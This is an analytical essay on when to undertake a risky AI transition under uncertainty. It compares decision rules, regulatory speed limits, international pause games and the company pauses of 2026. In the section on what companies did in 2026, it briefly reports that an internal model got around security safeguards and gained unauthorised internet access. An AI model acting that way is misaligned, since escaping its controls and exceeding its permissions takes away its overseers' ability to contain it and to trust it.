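If people can say how likely each parameter value is, they can weight the results by those probabilities. Often they can't defend any single set of probabilities, a situation economists call ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004) describes the standard illustration, a bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. The great majority of people choose the first urn.

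### Average the results, not the inputs

One shortcut is to put the average of each parameter into the model. Suppose the transition risk starts at 50%, the background hazard is 2.5% a year, and preparation removes 1%, 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year, each equally likely. At the average rate of about 20%, the best wait is 7.1 years and the chance of living to see a successful transition is 75%.

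But people who cross after 7.1 years will have a 45%, 64% or 83% chance of success, depending on which rate is true. The average of these is 64%, so the shortcut's estimate is 11 percentage points too high. Its date is also wrong, because the average chance of success is highest after 4.4 years, at 65%.

Using the average rate underestimates the remaining risk because slow preparation leaves far more risk than fast preparation can make up for. After seven years at the average rate, about 20% of the starting risk would remain. But the shares remaining in the three cases are 93%, 47% and less than 1%, which average 47%.

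Averaging the background hazard causes the opposite error. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 5% a year, and preparation removes 10% of the remaining transition risk each year, the best wait is 11.8 years. Using the average hazard of 2.5% would give 9.1 years. The starting risk is the one input we can safely average, but only if nobody will learn its true value before the transition, because the chance of success falls linearly as the starting risk rises.

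### Four rules for choosing

Let S(T) be the chance of success from crossing after T years. It takes a different value in each case, meaning each possible value of the unknown parameter. People could choose T by any of these rules:

- Expected value: give each case a probability and choose the date with the highest average S(T).
- Maximin: find the lowest S(T) for each date and choose the date on which this lowest value is highest. No probabilities are necessary.
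- Minimax regret: for each date and case, subtract S(T) from the best chance available in that case. The difference is the regret. Choose the date with the smallest maximum regret.
- Smooth ambiguity aversion: give each case a probability, but average φ(S(T)) instead of S(T), where φ is a function that rises more and more slowly. Bad cases then count for more than their probability alone would justify. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected value, and the more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maximin.

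The "worst case" in maximin is the least favourable value of the parameter, not the catastrophe itself, which is possible whichever date is chosen.

The next table applies the rules to the three preparation rates. Each entry in the first three result columns is e^(−0.025T) × (1 − p).

| Crossing date | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
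| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 37 points |
| In 2 years | 49% | 57% | 83% | 63% | 49% | 8 points |
| In 5 years | 46% | 62% | 87% | 65% | 46% | 4 points |
| In 10 years | 43% | 64% | 78% | 62% | 43% | 9 points |
| In 20 years | 36% | 57% | 61% | 51% | 36% | 26 points |

Under maximin, the best choice is to cross now, because in the worst case preparation achieves little and every year of waiting lowers the chance of success. Under minimax regret, the best choice is to wait five years, which loses less than four points whichever rate is true. If the rates are equally likely, five years is also best under expected value and under smooth ambiguity aversion with a logarithmic φ. If people can choose any date, the best wait is 4.4 years under expected value and 4.3 under minimax regret.

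Maximin seems a poor rule here. Compared with waiting five years, crossing now is four points better if preparation is slow but 37 points worse if it is fast. If the other two cases are equally likely, crossing now has the highest expected value of these five dates only when the slow case is more than about 93% likely.

Maximin can be much more reckless than that. Suppose people know that the transition risk is 90% but can't rule out that preparation does nothing to reduce it. In the worst case, waiting is useless, so they must choose between crossing immediately and never crossing. On Bostrom's figures, crossing is better than never crossing at any risk below 97%. Under maximin, they should therefore accept a 90% chance of catastrophe immediately, even if preparation would very probably have removed most of that risk.

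### When the starting risk is unknown

Now suppose that preparation certainly removes 10% of the risk a year, but the starting risk could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

| Crossing date | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 95% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50 points |
| In 2 years | 91% | 57% | 22% | 22% | 33 points |
| In 5 years | 86% | 62% | 39% | 39% | 17 points |
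| In 10 years | 77% | 64% | 52% | 52% | 18 points |
| In 15 years | 68% | 62% | 55% | 55% | 27 points |
| In 20 years | 60% | 57% | 54% | 54% | 35 points |

The maximin choice is now to wait about 15 years, because the worst case is a starting risk of 95% and preparation is known to work. Expected value gives 9.1 years if the average starting risk is 50%. With equal weights on the three columns, smooth ambiguity aversion with a logarithmic φ gives about 10 years. Minimax regret gives only 6.3 years, because a long wait loses the most when the transition was fairly safe from the start.

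Planning for the worst case can therefore lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on what is unknown. People wait longer if they don't know how dangerous the transition is, but go sooner if they don't know whether waiting helps or how large the background hazard is. For humanity as a whole, the best wait is about 60 years if the background hazard is 0.01% a year and 38 years if it is 0.1%, so someone who considers both possible and plans for the worst will wait 38 years.

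We can't get the combined answer by adding these effects. If the starting risk might be 95% and preparation might remove only 1% a year, the worst case has both features, and under maximin the wait is 28.5 years. As in the basic model, slowing preparation from 10% to 1% a year shortens the wait when the starting risk is 50% but lengthens it when the risk is 95%.

### Stopping with several priors

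The tables compare fixed dates. In an optimal stopping problem, such as the one for liver transplants, people can also respond to events along the way. Economists have extended maximin to these problems by replacing the single prior (the probability distribution people start with) with a set of priors. People value each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, shows how to solve such a problem by working backward from the last date. If X(t) is the payoff from stopping at date t, the value of the problem at that date is

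U(t) = max{ X(t), min E[U(t+1)] }

where the minimum runs over all the priors in the set. The best rule is to stop as soon as X(t) equals U(t). The method works only if the set of priors meets a condition on how it treats different dates. When it does, the person behaves exactly like someone who believes one particular worst prior, though which prior that is depends on the payoffs.

One of Riedel's examples is a driver who wants to park as close as possible to a ship's landing place, without knowing what share of the spaces is free. The driver should act as if the lowest plausible share were correct. If that share is one in a hundred, the driver should start looking 68 places before the landing and take the first free space. If it were one in ten, six places would be enough. The driver stops early because the value of a free space is known and only the spaces ahead are uncertain.

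Unlike a driver choosing a parking space, people deciding when to cross remain uncertain about the outcome until after they have committed. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, study a firm in this position, which owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory without knowing the odds of a boom. They find that more ambiguity makes the firm more likely to wait.

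In a made-up example, a factory costs 100 and earns 60 this year. Next year it will earn 150 in a boom or 20 in a slump. The firm can also wait a year and build only if there is a boom, in which case it makes a profit of 50.

| Chance of a boom | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 25 |
| Anywhere from 20% to 80%, judged by the worst | 6 | 10 |

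Pessimism lowers both values, but it lowers the value of building now by more, because a firm that waits can avoid the slump.

Miao and Wang describe a case in which ambiguity has the opposite effect. An investor can pay 145 for a project whose value is now 150. Next period, the value will either rise to 225 or fall to 75, and money received then is worth a fifth as much as money now. Investing now gives a profit of 5. If the chance of a rise is one half, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × (225 − 145) = 8, so the investor should wait. If the chance could be as low as a quarter, the worst-case value of waiting falls to 4, so the investor should invest now.

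Miao and Wang attribute the difference to where the ambiguity lies. If it concerns only what happens while people wait, it makes waiting less attractive, and they act sooner. If it also concerns what happens after they act, it makes both waiting and acting less attractive, and they may act later. For example, a firm deciding whether to leave an industry will leave sooner if it has doubts about the industry's future, but stay longer if it has doubts about what it could earn elsewhere.

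A transition involves both kinds of ambiguity. The preparation rate matters only to people who wait, so doubts about it are like the investor's doubts about the next price. The starting risk matters whenever people cross, but preparation shrinks it, so pessimism about it counts most against crossing immediately. The firm with the patent waits for the same reason.

### Which cases count?

The most serious objection to maximin is that its date depends on which cases people consider possible. In the first example, the slowest preparation rate was 1% a year. If people decided anything below 5% was implausible, the maximin date would move from now to about eight years away. Evidence that doesn't rule out the worst case has no effect on the date. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* makes the point that in models with several priors, the worst value replaces the best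 estimate, so the answer depends only on the range of possibilities.

Minimax regret has a related problem, because it also depends on which dates are available. In the table for the starting risk, it picks five years. Now suppose the technology won't be ready for two years. The largest regret from waiting ten years falls to 15 points, because regret is no longer measured against crossing immediately. The rule then picks ten years instead of five, and it is hard to see why removing an option it hadn't picked should double the wait.

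Expected value also depends on the choice of prior, but a small change in the prior usually has a small effect, while including one extreme case can change the maximin date completely.

A better reply is to give the worst case limited weight. Miao and Wang use a method called ε-contamination, in which people give their best prior a weight of 1 − ε and leave the remaining ε to any distribution. Planning for the worst then means putting only weight ε on the worst case. In the first table, with equal probabilities as the best prior, this rule picks five years, the same date as expected value, until ε reaches about 51%. It picks two years from there to about 90%, and crossing now above that.

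People can also defend the boundary of the set openly. Gan's guarantee, for example, requires a stated lower bound on the productivity of safety research. A critic can dispute that bound, which is more useful than disputing whether the regulator is cautious enough.

### Plans that people later abandon

Another objection is that ambiguity-averse people may abandon their own plans even if their preferences stay the same. Riedel gives an example with two moves, each either up or down. The chance of an up move is the same both times, but the person doesn't know whether it is one third or two thirds. Stopping before the first move gives a sure payoff, which we can set at 2.5. Stopping after one move pays 3 if the move was up and 1 if it was down. After two moves, the payoff is 6 if the moves differed and nothing if they were the same.

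At the start, waiting until the end looks best. The chance of two different moves is 4/9 under either prior, so this plan is worth 2.67. But if the first move is up, the person then needs a down move, which in the worst case has a chance of only one third. Continuing is then worth 2, so the person abandons the plan and stops for 3. At the start, a plan to stop after an up move and continue after a down move is worth only 2.33 in the worst case, so a person who foresaw the change of mind would stop immediately for 2.5.

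The plan fails because different priors are worst after different moves. Riedel solves this by enlarging the set with priors that combine the existing ones, such as a chance of one third on the first move and two thirds on the second. Waiting until the end is then worth only 2 in the worst case, so the person stops at once and never makes a plan they would later abandon.

This restores consistency, but the person, who believed that the chance was the same for both moves, now has to plan for it to change in the worst way. In a timing model, the assumption that preparation is either slow or fast throughout would become the assumption that it may be slow in any given year. That wouldn't change the maximin date in the first table, where the worst case is already slow preparation every year, but it could matter when people expect new information.

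Minimax regret can lead people to postpone crossing even when they learn nothing new. Suppose they plan to cross after 4.3 years, the minimax-regret date for the three preparation rates, but repeat the calculation every year. Each new calculation leaves out the dates that have passed, so people stop counting the regret of having missed them, and waiting longer looks better. They then cross after 5.9 years. If they recalculated constantly, they would wait about nine years. They can avoid this delay by measuring regret against all the original dates, including those that have passed.

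*Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) deals with inconsistency in another way. Its decision-maker puts a weight α on the worst prior and the rest on the best one, so α = 1 is ordinary maximin. On the five dates in the first table, lowering α from 1 to 0.95 changes the choice from crossing immediately to waiting two years. Because the decision-maker may later disagree with today's plan, the paper uses an equilibrium instead of a single optimal stopping time, meaning a rule that the decision-maker will still be willing to follow at each date.

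### Speed limits for a firm that knows more

When a firm controls the technology, regulators may also not know what the firm has learned or how much risk it is willing to take. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule gives society the best guarantee under this ambiguity.

In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its effect grows with the scale of use. The firm can increase the scale in each period but never reduce it. The firm and the regulator start with the same prior, and both may learn from use of the technology and from the passage of time. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It also tolerates more risk than society does, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the largest gains. The regulator can impose any combination of taxes, subsidies and bans.

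The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and it updates the cap as that information changes. The firm pays nothing if it scales up more slowly than the cap allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well in expectation under this rule as under direct control by the regulator, whatever the firm knows and however much extra risk it tolerates. No other rule has a better worst case, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than direct control.

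A simplified example shows why the firm's private knowledge can only help. Society will gain 10 from a technology if it is harmless and lose 30 if it is harmful, and the firm bears a third of the harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%, so society gains 2 on average from adoption and the cap allows it. If the firm knows nothing more, it adopts, and society's expected gain stays at 2. If the firm has found out whether the technology is harmful, it adopts only a harmless one, because it would lose 10 itself from a harmful one, and society's expected gain rises to 8. At a 30% chance of harm, society would lose 2 on average from adoption, so the cap forbids it, although an uninformed firm would still want to adopt.

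The speed limit also avoids the problem of abandoned plans. Of the rules that give the best guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. If the regulator added a subsidy for scaling up to the limit, for instance, it would later want to withdraw the subsidy, because the subsidy discourages the firm from stopping early when it has bad news.

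The model can also include preparation. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become beneficial over time as safety research or new laws take effect, improving more slowly at larger scales. The regulator has to solve a different problem to find the cap, but the results still hold.

The assumption about the firm's attitude to risk matters because a cap can't make an overcautious firm move faster. In the example, a firm that received only 2 of the 10 in benefits but bore all 30 of the harm would refuse to adopt, and society would get nothing instead of 2. A firm so reckless that it always scaled up to the cap would be less of a problem, since society would still get the 2 it expects under direct control.

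The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the regulator's prior. If the evidence supported a 40% chance of harm instead of 20%, the same cap would allow a technology with an average loss to society of 6. With the speed limit, the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows, but still has to estimate how dangerous the technology is and how much waiting will help.

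## Using the answer when nobody controls the date

With many dangerous technologies, several companies and governments can each bring the transition forward, but none of them can delay it alone. The models assume that a single decision-maker picks the date, which is one reason Bostrom declines to draw policies from his own results.

He discusses the problem under the heading "theory of second best", a term economists use for choices where the ideal option isn't available. In such cases, aiming for the ideal date can be a mistake, because trying and failing may leave people worse off than not trying.

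Suppose the transition risk is 50%, preparation cuts it by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 2.5% a year. A five-year pause raises a living person's chance of reaching a successful transition from 50% to 62%. But if the pause fails, a less careful developer takes over and makes the transition in five years at a 60% risk, which lowers the chance to 35%. Trying to pause is worthwhile only if the pause is at least 55% likely to hold. For humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-in-three chance of the pause holding is enough.

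### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have achieved more. AI development may also go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, development may move from civilian companies to the military, where outsiders see less of it.

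Like the AI Futures Project, Bostrom worries that computing power built up during a pause could cause an explosive advance when the pause ends. He adds that the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

A temporary pause could also become permanent, either by law or through repeated extensions. In Bostrom's basic example, crossing now gives an average of 700 years of life, waiting 9.4 years gives 910, and never crossing gives 40. A 24% chance that the pause never ends would cancel the gain from waiting. For humanity, whose best wait is 38 years, the chance would have to be nearly 50% to cancel the gain.

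Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these failures is, and they can't all happen together. For example, a pause that developers can easily evade is unlikely to keep the whole world from superintelligence forever. He also mentions that a failed campaign could have benefits, such as more money for safety research.

### Who does the pausing

Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive. A company that is ahead when the capability arrives can use its lead to take extra precautions and still finish first. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also decides to stop. But the pause would be short, since Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead in AI and that any lead amounts to a few months.

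A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and abuse of power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement against AI than from officials' technical judgment. The government could instead allow deployment once a system meets a safety standard, but he doubts anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

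An international prohibition could cover military programmes too. But strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, making this the pause most likely to become permanent, and the enforcement system could become oppressive. With loose enforcement, the least cooperative states would carry on. A narrower deal might avoid some of these problems. If the United States and China were equally advanced just before a dangerous step, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

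This comparison depends partly on whose interests count. If safety research advances quickly during the pause, a leader's pause of a few months may be nearly long enough for people alive today. Someone who wants to wait 38 years for humanity's sake would gain very little from such a short pause, and so has more reason to accept the dangers of a government or international one.

### When better safety brings the date forward

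Sharing safety research to avoid these problems can also backfire, through what Binder calls a risk compensation effect. In Binder's model, a government that fears for its own survival will cross at a higher risk than is best for humanity, about 9% instead of 1% in the earlier example. A shared safety technique could therefore make the transition safe enough for the government to attempt while it is still much too dangerous for humanity.

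Whether humanity ends up worse off depends on what would have happened without the technique. If the government would eventually have crossed at 9% anyway, sharing the technique only brings the same gamble forward, and humanity gains slightly because it spends less time exposed to other dangers.

The harm arises when a more careful developer would otherwise have gone first. Suppose a careful project will cross in 20 years at a 1% risk. The government's system carries an 80% risk today, and that risk would take 21 years to fall to 9%. If the project publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 20%, the government will cross in eight years, and humanity's chance of success will fall from 97% to 91%.

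A participant in the forum discussion of *Notes on risk compensation* points out that risk compensation occurs only if developers are holding back. If they are going at full speed regardless of the risk, better safety can't make them go faster, so safety work is simply good. If they are holding back, the participant worries most about the developer who sees the least danger, and thinks the world would be much safer if developers agreed more closely on how large the risk is.

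### How long could two rivals hold a pause?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. When its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

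T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that relies heavily on copying therefore takes much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. In Gan's example it takes 12 months, but this is an input. He takes both the six-month lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's guesses and works backwards to the amount of copying, which comes to 81% of the follower's initial progress.

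If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding computing power. A secret programme that starts later can therefore catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

The other country has to discover the cheating within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

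| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
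| Catastrophe risks come from Gan's own development scenario | 10.4, and it can't begin until month 6.1 |

Gan says the shrinking catch-up time comes from the physical model, while the dates come from inputs he chose. He has no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, and his figure for the cost of monitoring is also illustrative, so the dates can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking is a firmer result, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. In this model, an agreement that also froze computing power would keep the catch-up time constant.

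The safety benefit also depends heavily on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If it does, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 7%. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

Rivalry can also reverse the effect of domestic rules. The monthly risk ceiling from Gan's earlier work slightly lowers the risk when there is no rival, but when a follower is racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

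### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In Gan's game, a country always does better by cheating unless its rival is likely to catch it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that fear of catastrophe could be enough to make countries stop.

Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both of them C. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

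C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here P is its chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. A similar formula gives the cost at which it should pause even if the rival races. The table applies both formulas to a winner-takes-all contest, where W = 1.

| State | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
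| Leader with P = 88%, σ = 0.1 | Always | C above 1.4 |
| That leader's rival, σ = 0.1 | C above 3.6 | C above 16 |
| Either of two equal rivals, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Two equal rivals should both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values, each should pause only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A clear leader has much more reason to pause than its rival does, so a responsible leader could pause while its rival keeps going.

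Nobody has measured C, and the 15% is a judgment based on surveys. If that figure were 30%, equal rivals should pause together once C is above 0.6, but pausing alone would require a C of about 21 instead of 8.9. This happens because, in the model, a more dangerous race is also a faster one.

The model's "pause" is also more like careful development than a halt, because a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, it wins safely. The model's comparison with reckless development therefore leaves out what people lose while nobody has the technology.

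Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but weak evidence that a government would give up a strategic advantage. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

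### What the companies did in 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development to gain "an extra year or two". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

The actual pauses have been much shorter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

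UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks or more. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

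This kind of restraint makes risk compensation possible. A company that waits until its safeguards are good enough will start sooner if someone gives it better ones. The earlier start is no reason to withhold better safeguards, as long as the company's standard for starting is high enough.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that he wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They didn't say what should happen to a company that exceeds the limit.

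### Is a longer delay feasible?

Companies have now shown that they can postpone valuable work before a disaster forces them to. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for doing so. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a broker's favourable rating and the company's inclusion in a stock index may explain some of that. Countries have also managed harder things. Gan points to nuclear arms limits and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which relied on terms the parties could check. A pause in AI would need the cooperation of only a few leading powers, all of which could lose everything in a catastrophe.

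The first point in the case against is that no pause so far has lasted long enough to show whether a company would stay paused while a competitor overtook it. *The AGI race and existential risk* describes a model in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Amodei himself says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A private agreement to slow down might also count as illegal collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

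The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that delays of weeks are possible. A year or two seems possible if monitoring is cheap and the leading countries aren't too evenly matched, but nothing in these models or in recent practice suggests that a 38-year wait is achievable. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States and China from 2035 goes well beyond the dates in Gan's examples.

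If only a short delay is available, its timing matters a great deal. At the usual 10% rate of preparation, a delay would lower a 50% risk to 45% after one year or 41% after two. In the earlier example of a burst of safety progress just after the capability arrives, the same delay would lower it to 20% after one year or 19% after two. A country that uses up its rivals' patience on an early pause may not get another when the capability arrives.
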